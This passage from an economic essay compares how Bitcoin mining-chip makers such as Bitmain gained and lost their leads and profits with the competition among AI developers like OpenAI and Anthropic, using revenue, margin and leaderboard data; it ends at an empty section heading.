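| ASICMiner's first ASIC | 19% of the network in July 2013, perhaps more earlier | Four months | BitFury's better chip |
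| BitFury's 55 nm design | Ninefold in energy at first | About ten months | 28 nm chips with better designs |
| Monero's secret ASICs | Probably over half of the network, among several groups | Six months to a year | A change to the puzzle |
| Covert AsicBoost (disputed) | 20–30% of energy | Unknown | An upgrade, and an open version |

Competitors in Bitcoin mining always knew exactly what calculation their chips had to perform, because the hash function was public and never changed. To catch up with a leader, they only had to do that calculation with less energy. The first ASIC teams could start from working FPGA designs. Designers could check a new chip's answers on any old computer and compare its energy use with the figures on a rival's sales page.

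The leader also didn't own the factories that made its chips, so it couldn't keep rivals out of them. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made chips for Avalon, KnCMiner, HashFast and Bitmain, while GlobalFoundries made them for Butterfly Labs and CoinTerra. A newcomer with enough money could often buy access to a manufacturing process as good as the leader's, or a newer one. By 2019 nearly all mining chips came from TSMC or Samsung, as Vorick noted, so this access depended on two companies' willingness to serve everyone.

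Know-how also spread through people. Wu had invested in ASICMiner before he co-founded Bitmain in 2013. Yang Zuoxing, who led the design of Bitmain's Antminer S9, later left to start a competitor, MicroBT. CoinDesk reported that Bitmain sued him for patent infringement and lost.

Advance payment let chip designers enter with almost no capital. Avalon's customers paid about $390,000 before seeing a chip, and Butterfly Labs raised a large part of its development costs in a day. Selling in advance also limited what a successful designer could do with its lead, because it could not mine with machines it had already sold. ASICMiner avoided this by selling shares instead, but then ran out of room for its machines. Monero's secret miners had neither problem, and their lead is the longest in the table, except possibly for BitFury's.

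Finally, each new generation of chips improved less on the last. The first ASICs used processes that were many years out of date, so a rival could overtake them by paying for a newer one. Energy per guess fell by a factor of nearly 80 between ASICMiner's first chip and the Antminer S9 of 2016. Once several companies were using the newest process available, none could get that far ahead again until the foundries improved. The S21 XP, released eight years after the S9, uses about a seventh as much energy per guess.

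Slower progress made leads smaller, but it could also have made them last longer, because a rival had to wait for a new manufacturing process instead of buying an existing one. The S9 remained the most common Bitcoin machine until 2020, when, according to Helmy (2020) in *Coin Metrics' State of the Network*, a newer Bitmain model was replacing it. Four years was a very long time by the standards of 2013. But Bitmain sold the S9 to anyone who could pay, so a miner with thousands of them had no technical lead over other buyers.

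## How much of the profit went to the chip makers

Buyers of Bitmain's S9 had no lead over one another, but Bitmain could profit from every machine it sold them. Free entry drives miners' profits towards zero because they end up spending the whole prize. Free entry doesn't determine who receives that money or how much of it they keep as profit.

Suppose the network pays miners $100 a day, and each machine uses $1 of power a day and costs the equivalent of $1 a day to build. If manufacturers sell at cost, miners will run 50 machines and spend the whole $100 on power and machines. Now suppose only one company can build the machines, and it charges the equivalent of $3 a day for each. Miners can then afford only 25. They spend $25 on power and $75 on machines, and the manufacturer keeps $50 of that as profit. Miners make no profit in either case, so thin mining margins don't rule out a very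 profitable supplier.

This manufacturer would gain by raising its price further and selling even fewer machines, much as Ma and colleagues' monopolist would do best by running the network on a laptop. Real manufacturers can't cut sales that far, because the machines they have already sold keep running and rivals can undercut them.

### Why so few companies make mining machines

A chip costs the same to design however many the company sells. The masks, the glass plates that carry the chip's pattern, are one of the largest fixed costs. Taylor put their cost at about $500,000 for Butterfly Labs' 65 nm chip. By 2019 a set for a 14 or 16 nm chip cost $3–5 million, according to Vorick's *ASIC design for mining*. A $5 million set adds $5,000 to the cost of each machine if the company sells a thousand of them, but $10 if it sells half a million. Zubair Ahmad of Proto, the mining-hardware business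 of the payments company Block, wrote in *Could ASICs give bitcoin mining its PC moment?* (2025) that one mistake at the last step before production can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Most chip designers let software place the wires. Few engineers can do it by hand, but Vorick said those who do get results two to five times better. Even a simple chip takes them at least six months. That would be a waste of time for a graphics processor, which the next model soon replaces, but it makes sense for Bitcoin because the hash function never changes.

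The design of the machine around the chip also affected efficiency and cost. Bitmain's S15 used 42 joules per trillion guesses at the chip, and its fans and power supply raised that to 57 at the wall socket. Vorick had seen competitors design a chip that was only as efficient on its own as a complete S9, then lose another 40% when they put it on a board. He estimated that Bitmain could build an S15 for about $1,200, whereas a conventional design might cost $5,000. Bitmain never published its cost, and Vorick ran a competing company.

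The number of manufacturers fell quickly. When Bitmain started in 2013, it had more than 20 competitors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China*. In 2019 Vorick counted five major companies.

### What a buyer should pay

A machine should cost no more, under Taylor's rule, than the income its owner expects from it, minus running costs, plus its resale value. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical machine that costs $200 to build, uses $20 of power every two weeks and has no resale value. It earns $100 in its first two weeks at today's coin price. Its income then shrinks as difficulty grows by 13.7% every two weeks, the average up to 2017, and the owner switches it off when the income no longer covers the power bill.

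| Coin price | Weeks in use | Lifetime income | Lifetime power | Most a buyer should pay | Maker's gross margin at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 16 | $266 | $160 | $106 | Loss |
| Today's | 26 | $674 | $260 | $414 | 52% |
| Twice today's | 36 | $1,495 | $360 | $1,135 | 82% |

Doubling the coin's price nearly triples what the machine is worth, and halving it removes about three quarters of its value. The actual effects are slightly smaller than the table shows, because difficulty grows faster when the coin's price is high. The machine always costs $200 to build, so the maker's margin swings from a loss to 82% with no change in its product or competitors.

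A maker without close rivals can charge nearly the full amount in the fifth column. If several makers have equally good machines, they will cut prices towards $200 to win orders. Miners gain from this only briefly, because they buy more machines at the lower price, which makes difficulty grow faster and reduces a new machine's expected earnings after power costs to about $200 too.

### Bitmain's boom and losses

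Bitmain disclosed its finances in September 2018, when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its draft prospectus put its share of the world market for mining hardware at 74.5%, according to Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018). The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan based this estimate on 2017 sales revenue, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*, and included machines for other cryptocurrencies as well as Bitcoin.

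In 2017 Bitmain had revenue of $2.5 billion and a gross profit (revenue minus production costs) of $1.2 billion, according to The Block's *Bitmain files for IPO on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2018). Bitcoin issued about 660,000 coins that year, worth roughly $2.6 billion at an average price of around $4,000. Bitmain's revenue was almost as large as the value of all the new coins, and its gross profit was nearly half of that value. In that boom year, a very large part of what miners hoped to earn therefore went to Bitmain, their main supplier. This doesn't mean that Bitmain took half of all mining income, because some of its machines mined other currencies and buyers expected to earn the money back over more than one year.

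The next table takes its 2016 and 2017 margins from Bitcoin Magazine. Its revenue and quarterly results come from *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* by BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange.

| | 2016 | 2017 | January–March 2018 | April–June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $278 million | $2,529 million | $1,896 million | $949 million |
| Gross profit ÷ revenue | 54% | 48% | 60% | −11% |

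Marinova (2018), in *Bitcoin Mining Company Bitmain Hit $1.1 Billion in Profits in Q1 2018*, reported the first-quarter profit from a leaked email. The prospectus gave a net profit of $742 million for the first half of 2018, so BitMEX Research subtracted the first-quarter figure and got a second-quarter loss of $395 million.

That may be too high. BitMEX Research's figure for Bitmain's 2017 gross profit is about $240 million higher than the prospectus's, roughly the amount Bitmain wrote off that year on failed chips and unsold stock. If the leaked first-quarter figure also leaves out such costs, part of the loss belongs to the first quarter. The figures for the full half-year don't have this problem, and they also show gross margin falling, from 48% in 2017 to 36%.

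In early 2018 Bitmain expected the boom to continue and ordered a large quantity of chips from its suppliers. The coin's price fell instead, and Bitmain had to cut its prices and write down its inventory by $391 million. BitMEX Research also argued that Bitmain had tried at least three new chip designs that failed, at 16, 12 and 10 nm, and estimated the company's write-offs on chips and advance payments at $493 million over 18 months. That figure may include working machines that Bitmain couldn't sell.

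Bitmain raised $785 million from investors between August 2017 and August 2018. BitMEX Research thought that Bitmain would have nearly run out of cash without this money. In the last round, investors paid $442 million for 3.07% of the shares, valuing the company at about $14 billion. In December 2018, Bitmain laid off about half of its 3,000 employees. It had reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong, but its application expired on 26 March 2019, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019).

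The coin's price explains more than a market share of about three quarters, which can't account for both a 60% margin and a loss within six months. A falling price hurts manufacturers more than it hurts miners. As in Prat and Walter's model, miners whose income falls below the ceiling keep running the machines they have but stop buying new ones. Mining revenue might drop by a third while machine sales almost stop. Manufacturers will already have ordered their next chips, because foundries need 75–100 days to make a 16 nm chip, by Vorick's estimate.

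### Margins and competitors since then

Bitmain, a private company, has not had to publish its accounts since its listing failed. The best evidence for later margins is a remark by Yang Zuoxing, the founder of MicroBT, at a conference in 2026. He said that peak gross margins on mining machines had fallen from 80–90% in 2017 to 20–30% in 2025, according to 吴说区块链's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a monthly Chinese-language digest of mining news. His 2017 figure is far above Bitmain's 48%, probably because he was thinking of the best machines in the best months, while Bitmain's figure was an average over the year that included the cost of failed chips.

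A high bitcoin price alone does not produce high margins for manufacturers, because buyers care about how much a new machine will earn. Bitcoin's price was several times higher in 2025 than in 2017, but the hashrate had grown even more, so a petahash earned about $35 a day in November 2025, down from about $750 in July 2017. Manufacturers therefore profit from a price rise for about as long as miners do, until enough new machines are running to bring earnings back down.

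Bitmain's market share did not fall along with its industry's margins. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), 46 firms that mined mostly in North America reported whose machines they were running on 30 June 2024. Measured by hashrate, Bitmain had made 82% of the machines, MicroBT 15% and Canaan 2.1%. Because the sample was mostly North American and the machines had been bought over several years, the figures don't establish whether Bitmain's share of sales had risen since 2017. Between 2017 and 2024, Bitmain's two founders fought over control of the company, and competitors won some of its customers. The fight ended in 2021, when Wu left and took over Bitdeer, which had been part of Bitmain.

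Vorick predicted in 2019 that any coin paying miners more than $1 billion a year would attract enough manufacturers for competition to limit their profits. Bitcoin pays nearly ten times that, even at the low prices of late 2026. He seems to have been wrong about the number of manufacturers but partly right about the result. If Yang's figures are right, margins have fallen to a third of their old level or less. One strong competitor may be enough to stop a maker from charging the full value of a machine. A maker also competes with its own older machines, which stay useful for longer now that the hardware improves more slowly.

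New companies continue to enter the market. Cambridge Judge Business School named Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto as newcomers with notable advance orders and support from established miners. But money and experience with chips do not guarantee success. Intel, one of the world's largest chip companies, launched a mining chip called Blockscale in April 2022 and announced a year later that it would discontinue the product. Bitcoin lost about a third of its value over that year. Ahmad suggested that other well-known chip companies stayed out because of the cost, the complexity and doubts about mining's future.

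Mining machines are hard to sell in December 2026 because they earn so little. The better of Belov's two machines, Bitmain's S21 XP, earned $280 a year after paying for power at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Over four years that would be about $1,120, less than Vorick's estimate of what the older S15 cost to build. Only buyers who have cheaper power or expect a higher coin price have a reason to pay much more. Some still bought in the middle of the year, when hashprice was around $30. The mining company BitFuFu installed 1,200 S21 XPs in June and planned to add 2,000 in July, according to 吴说区块链.

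The manufacturers have been looking for other income. Yang told his audience that mining's golden age was over and advised miners to consider running AI models for customers. Canaan (2026) called itself an innovator in "compute and energy infrastructure" in its second-quarter results. It also mines, though it produced only 64 coins in June. Bitdeer produced 990 coins that month, nearly five times as many as a year earlier. One reason for Bitdeer's growth may be that a manufacturer can mine with the machines it can't sell for what they cost.

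### Why sell a machine that mints money?

In 2013, when the first ASICs seemed able to pay for themselves within days, Princeton CITP asked why their makers would sell them, or even mention them, instead of mining in secret. The post considered three answers: buyers might have cheaper electricity, Avalon might have needed the money, and Butterfly Labs said it wanted many owners so nobody could take control of Bitcoin. The writer found none of them fully convincing.

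A maker can collect a mining machine's expected income in advance by selling it. If buyers are competing for a machine and expect it to earn $414 after power costs, they will pay close to $414. The maker should keep the machine only if it can earn more from it than the highest bidder can.

A chip maker often can't earn as much from a machine as a miner can, because the machine is worth more to whoever has the cheapest power. In early December 2026, an S21 XP earned its owner 77 cents a day after electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but $2.52 at three cents. A maker that pays five cents should therefore sell to a miner that pays three, at any price between what the machine is worth to each. Cheap power is also limited at any one site, so a maker that kept all its machines would soon have to run some in worse places. ASICMiner planned to keep its machines but ran out of room for them.

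A sale also passes the risk to the buyer. In the earlier example, a miner that pays $414 for a machine will lose about $300 if the coin's price halves the next day, while the maker keeps its $214 profit. The maker is already exposed to the coin's price through its unsold stock and future orders, and mining with its own machines would increase that exposure. Some buyers are more optimistic than the maker about the coin's price, and will pay more than the maker thinks the machine is worth.

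Chip makers also needed cash. Both the first makers and large ones used their customers' money to pay for their chips. Bitmain's prospectus listed a fall in customers' advance payments among the effects of the 2018 slump. A company that mines has to pay for its chips first and wait months for the income.

Finally, a maker that kept all its machines could reduce the value of the coins they mined. A reader of the Princeton post commented that Bitcoin's reputation and exchange rate would suffer if people discovered makers mining in secret, which gave makers a reason to be open. A Bitmain employee later made a similar argument in a reply to a customer, writing that the company's "entire business depends on the value of those cryptocurrencies". This risk probably matters only to a company large enough to threaten control of the network, and it didn't deter Monero's secret miners, who may have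 expected nobody to notice.

However, Taylor gave three reasons why a company that designs chips should also run them. It can design the chip, machine and building to suit one another, without allowing for customers' different voltages, temperatures and customs rules. It can start mining sooner because it doesn't have to package, troubleshoot and ship a finished product. And it doesn't have to spend time adjusting the chip until it meets its advertised figures.

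The second and third reasons are about time, which was very valuable when difficulty was growing fast. For the $414 machine, a two-week delay costs the owner $80, or 19% of its value. A twelve-week delay reduces its value to $88, less than half of what it cost to build. Large miners therefore negotiated to receive the first machines of each new model, as Taylor noted. According to *From Sia*, Gerard's blog post about Vorick's claims, Vorick knew in 2018 of mining farms that would pay millions of dollars for exclusive use of a new chip design. Such a deal pays the designer at once and lets the buyer keep the lead.

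Taylor found in 2017 that combining chip making and mining had become common, and BitFury ran its own chips in data centres in Georgia, Iceland and Finland. But Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, mostly sold its machines, and hardware brought in 94.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2018, according to Ledger Insights. The case for keeping machines has since weakened in one respect, because network difficulty was lower in late 2026 than a year earlier and a few weeks' delay costs little.

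### Vorick's charge against Bitmain

A maker that sells its machines has another advantage over one that keeps them. Suppose a network has 100 identical machines. If their maker owns them all, it gains nothing by adding another 100, since it already wins every coin. If it has sold the first 100, it can sell 100 more, which halves the first customers' income. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase described this problem for any durable product with a single seller. After each sale, the seller has a reason to sell more, at the expense of earlier buyers. Buyers who expect this will pay less from the start, unless the seller can convince them that it will stop.

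In May 2018 Vorick accused Bitmain of exploiting buyers in this way. The case concerned the Antminer A3, a machine for mining Siacoin, the currency of his own storage network. *ASICs and Mining Centralization* quotes his account at length:

1. By his estimate, Bitmain spent less than $10 million on bringing the A3 to market, and took more than $20 million in orders within eight minutes of announcing it.
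2. It delivered a small first batch in under ten days. Some owners posted videos in which a single machine earned $800 a day, and demand soared.
3. It then sold a much larger second batch, for more than $100 million in Vorick's estimate.
4. All the Siacoin that these machines could ever mine was worth less than the buyers had paid, so that as a group they would lose money even if their electricity were free.

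Vorick gave the example of a currency that pays miners $10 million a month. If a generation of machines stays useful for a year, their owners can earn at most $120 million in total, however many machines there are. If the maker sells the machines for more than that in total, some buyers must lose money. Vorick called this flooding and said Bitmain had done something similar with machines for another currency, Dash.

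Bitmain (2018) replied that it had sold only one machine to each customer at launch and had limited the number sold in each round, to prevent hoarding. It dismissed Vorick's calculations as speculative.

Vorick admitted he didn't know how many A3s Bitmain had sold. He also had a commercial interest, since his company, Obelisk, was about to deliver a competing machine. But Bitmain's answer that it limited sales to one per customer doesn't refute him, because that doesn't limit the total. In the comments below the reply, an employee said that the limit had applied to the first batch and was then increased. When a customer asked how many machines were in each batch, the employee pointed to new reports on shipments of a different model but gave no number for the A3.

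Another customer wrote that his A3's earnings had fallen from $11 a day to about $2 in the time it took to set it up. Flooding the market with A3s would have that effect, but so would a falling coin price or new machines from other makers. Nobody has proven that Bitmain knowingly sold more machines than the rewards could repay. Only Bitmain knew how many machines were in each batch. That number would settle the question, and buyers also needed it to work out what an A3 was worth.

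Vorick also accused Bitmain of obstructing competitors who tried to manufacture in China. Obelisk's manufacturer there withdrew at short notice, which he said cost the company more than $2 million. Bitmain called the accusation a conspiracy theory, and pointed out that China had a huge number of suppliers and that Vorick had said he had no evidence. His account of the cancellation may well be accurate, but he could not connect it to Bitmain.

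### The foundries above the chip makers

The chip makers in turn depend on TSMC and Samsung because, according to Vorick, mining chips made on 28 nm or older processes were generally no longer competitive by 2019. He thought Samsung was ahead at the time but expected it to fall behind again.

In the first half of 2018, Bitmain paid $1.5 billion to the companies that made, packaged and tested its chips, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). That was more than half of its revenue and about one and a half times its gross profit. Even while Bitmain supplied most of the industry, its manufacturing partners received more of the miners' money than it kept. How much of this was profit for them is unknown.

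TSMC also carried less of the risk. According to BitMEX Research, Bitmain had $653 million in advance payments with TSMC at the end of June 2018, and had to write off some of its earlier advances when chips failed or demand disappeared. The chip designer loses money if its design doesn't work or the coin's price falls before the machines are ready, while the foundry already has the designer's payment. TSMC also made chips for Bitmain's competitors, so its income didn't depend on which of them won.

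A small customer may not get any production capacity at an advanced foundry. Ahmad named the very limited capacity of these foundries as one of the main obstacles for a new mining-chip company, even one with an excellent design. Mining chips compete for that capacity with chips for phones and AI.

A chip designer can also lose access to a manufacturer for reasons unrelated to mining. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate that designs AI chips, after a TSMC-made chip was found in a processor by the Chinese company Huawei. The restriction did not cover Bitmain's mining business, but a mining-chip designer under the same restriction would have had almost no other manufacturer able to make a competitive chip.

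## Prize, entry and outside money among AI developers

Bitmain made a fortune from mining for a while, but none of its customers pulled away from the others. The argument that AI developers will fare no better has four premises:

1. The total prize is fixed, so a contestant can gain only what others lose.
2. The product is uniform. One guess is as good as another, so nobody can charge more for theirs.
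3. Rivals can enter whenever entry pays.
4. Outside capital is available to all, so a leader's revenue has to compete with investors' money.

If all of these premises are true, Arnosti and Weinberg's formula implies that a contestant's share settles near its cost advantage. An AI developer could then hold half of the world's compute only if its costs were about half of its rivals'. If a premise is false for AI, the argument no longer supports this conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true because some differences from mining put a leader at a disadvantage.

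### A market that grows with the models

AI developers sell a service that customers buy far more of each year, rather than sharing a fixed payout. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

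In the next table, OpenAI's figures come from 张's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) and Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Anthropic's figures come mostly from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on Anthropic's prospectus.

| | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | about $10 billion |
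| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Combined revenue | $10.4 billion | $18.3 billion | about $27 billion |
| Anthropic's part of it | 45% | 63% | 63% |
| Combined operating costs ÷ revenue | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters, and OpenAI's grew too. If the two companies had been dividing a fixed prize, OpenAI would have lost what Anthropic gained. The first premise, that the prize is fixed, is therefore false for AI, at least for now.

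A growing prize does not by itself help the leader. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a prize ten times as large leaves every miner's share the same. A leader benefits only if its own spending enlarges the market. The following extension of their formula is illustrative and has not been published. Suppose that doubling the industry's compute multiplies its revenue by 2^β, where β is 0 in mining and between 0 and 1 in AI.

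1. A developer with a share *s* of all compute earns the same share of all revenue.
2. When it adds a chip, that chip earns the going rate. The chip also lowers the earnings of the developer's other chips, but by less than in mining, because total revenue rises. To its owner, the chip is worth the going rate × (1 − (1 − β) × s).
3. The developer keeps buying until that value equals its cost. Newcomers who can enter without limit push the going rate down to their own cost, so

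share = cost advantage ÷ (1 − β)

| β | Extra revenue when the industry doubles its compute | Leader's share if it is 10% cheaper | Leader's share if it is 20% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mining) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 40% | 80% |

A large AI developer therefore has less reason than a large miner to stop expanding. But market growth only magnifies an existing cost advantage, and developers with equal costs would have equal shares at any β. We can't infer β from revenue figures, because developers added compute, improved their software and signed up new customers at the same time.

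OpenAI's recent releases suggest that spending doesn't automatically increase a developer's revenue. It released GPT-6 in September 2026, customers liked it, and revenue for the quarter rose by nearly 50%. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, which followed on 17 November. 虎嗅 reports that GPT-6.2 had a 5.9% share of API spending (what other companies pay to use the models in their own software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage of its launch. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below plan. Yet the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it had forecast. GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the flat revenue, because most of those two months came before its release.

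The last row of the table shows another difference from mining. In the simplest contest model, two equal miners together spend half of the prize. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent one and a half times their combined revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI accounted for nearly all of the excess. Spending that much makes sense only if most of the prize they are competing for is in the future.

Recent models of the AI race make the same assumption. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), labs divide their compute between customers, safety and research, and those that reach the most advanced AI earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize. Income from customers along the way does not count. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) assumes that each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so total profit can grow even though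 each firm's progress hurts the other. Its leading example divides a prize by Tullock's rule, under which a firm with a tenth of the prize gains about 9% in profit when it improves its technology by 10%, but a firm with half gains only about 5%. A firm that falls behind therefore still has a reason to keep racing. Both papers are mainly about the risk of disaster, and neither estimates any firm's share of compute.

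### Different models, restless customers

AI customers pay a lot for better models, whereas nobody prefers one Bitcoin miner's guesses to another's. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, five times the price of its smaller Sonnet 5.5. Unlike a miner, a developer with the best model can therefore win the best-paid work.

A developer can also lose business quickly. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and fell behind within six months, which is hard to reconcile with a loop in which revenue alone secures the next round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to people disliking several Claude releases while OpenAI had an impressive new model.

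The best data on how far apart the models are comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), which uses data from LM Arena and OpenRouter. On the LM Arena website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons with it. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, supplied 620 days of usage figures.

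Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the twentieth by 61%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. Developers releasing many similar models could be enough to produce this pattern, so Raman and colleagues also counted developers. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the top one had grown 2.4-fold.

Developers that had fallen further behind in a category, such as coding or creative writing, tended to improve more with their next release. Each additional ten points in a developer's gap to its best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test. The calculation compares each developer with its own usual progress in that category, so it would give the same result for one that recovers from bad patches but always stays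 somewhat behind. It therefore doesn't show that a new release closes half of the gap.

Usage on OpenRouter also spread out, with the effective number of developers rising 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure equals the actual number when all developers have equal shares and is lower when a few dominate, so four developers with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as 1.9. Models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the tokens, so customers spread most of their work among good models.

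These measures all suggest that leading AI developers find it hard to pull away from their rivals, but each has a weakness. People voting on everyday questions may be unable to tell the best models apart, which would shrink the gaps in ratings even if the gaps on difficult work stayed large. OpenRouter is made for switching between models, so its users probably switch more than others do. Token counts also don't measure revenue. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth, according to Sacra, in a quarter when Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. Usage became more evenly spread among developers over a period in which revenue shifted heavily towards one of them.

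Larger customers behave somewhat like OpenRouter's. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which model does it better. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. According to 虎嗅, OpenAI had decided to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool, but reversed the decision. Cursor had alternatives, and one of its own models is adapted from a free Chinese model.

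A company that has connected a model to its files, trained its staff and written instructions for one system has to redo some of that work to switch to another. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in 2026 as a year earlier, which is equally consistent with customers being locked in and with customers finding new uses for a product they could leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes described deep integration into clients' work as a hurdle that Anthropic still had to clear.

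### Falling prices and what they leave

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) repeats a claim from a debate about taxing AI that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. That number can't describe what customers pay for the best models, or revenue would have collapsed. In a better-documented example, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in late July 2026 without changing the models, as 张 reports. OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn as much from Luna as before.

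Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and discounts for some customers reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, saw this as a possible sign of pressure from competitors. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so extra usage outweighed the cuts many times over. Most customers evidently respond to lower prices by buying more, or by moving to a newer model at a similar price, rather than by spending less on the same work.

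That may not last. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain. At 40% of them, AI had cut costs by less than 10%.

A developer's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's was 42% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to 张. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter, before the company had published its accounts. According to those accounts, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter and $1.72 in the next. The decline came mainly from $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. These ratios don't give a gross margin, as Sacra points out, because the computing bill includes research.

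A margin of around 40% is well above the 15% that the better of Belov's two mining machines had left after paying for electricity in early December, but it excludes the cost of research, just as the miner's margin excludes the cost of the machine. OpenAI's gross profit in the first quarter was $2.2 billion, and its research cost $8.6 billion. Anthropic had a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter and a $567 million loss in the third. Excluding charitable donations and employees' shares, its margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. So far, Anthropic has shown that it can roughly cover its costs at the frontier, but neither developer has shown the large, lasting profits that would finance a runaway lead.

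### Two kinds of entry

A Bitcoin miner with one machine pays about the same per guess as a miner with ten thousand, but a new AI developer has to pay for a model before it can serve its first customer. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025 and would soon approach $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. The research behind it costs far more. At a gross margin of 39%, OpenAI would have needed about $22 billion in quarterly revenue, nearly four times what it had, to cover its $8.6 billion of research in early 2026.

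The developer pays these costs once, however many people use the model. A rival with the same research programme and a tenth of the customers would spend ten times as much on research per customer. Masks for mining chips were a similar fixed cost that put smaller chip makers at a disadvantage, and only a handful of chip makers survived. A bigger prize makes room for more miners, but leading AI developers can respond to a bigger market by spending more on research. That raises the cost of keeping up, so the market may support no more developers than before.

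New laboratories are trying anyway. The forecasting firm FutureSearch assessed six of them in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The dates in the table are the firm's median forecasts of when each laboratory will have one of the world's top five models.

| Laboratory | Raised so far | Forecast power capacity, end of 2028 | Forecast date at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 |
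| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | first round still open | 0.21 GW | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.028 GW | June 2039 |

The six capacity forecasts add up to about 1.7 gigawatts in 2028, less than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025. Two of the laboratories have released models. Reflection AI's first model scored 30 on an index where the fifth-place model scored 54, and Thinking Machines' first model would score about 25 on the same scale.

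These are one firm's judgments, and the author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious". The ranges are also very wide, with Safe Superintelligence's running from November 2027 to July 2039. Some of the founders are betting that a different method will work better, in which case current rankings would be a poor measure of their progress. But investors' money alone has clearly not put these laboratories in the position of a bitcoin miner, who orders machines and earns the same per guess as every other miner.

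Anthropic is the best counterexample. It started in 2021 with a first funding round of $124 million and passed OpenAI in revenue five years later. But a leading model cost much less to develop then, and a newcomer with $124 million could not train one today.

Entry is much easier one step behind the frontier. Some developers, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model and sell access to it from rented chips, without paying for the research. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, and American companies such as Fireworks now sell access to it. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model.

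Selling access to a published model is similar to Bitcoin mining. The product is the same whoever runs it, any company can join, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. A leading developer can therefore charge a premium only for what its models do better than published ones. The price of any particular ability falls over time, as Prat and Walter's ceiling on mining revenue does, but here it falls because someone publishes a model with that ability. The leader has to keep producing new abilities to keep its margin, and each one stays exclusive only until others copy it. For example, Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI had a competing product in April.

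In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and the largest American developers keep their best models to themselves. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more competitors, so new entrants would not necessarily make the leaders spend less.

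### Money from outside the race

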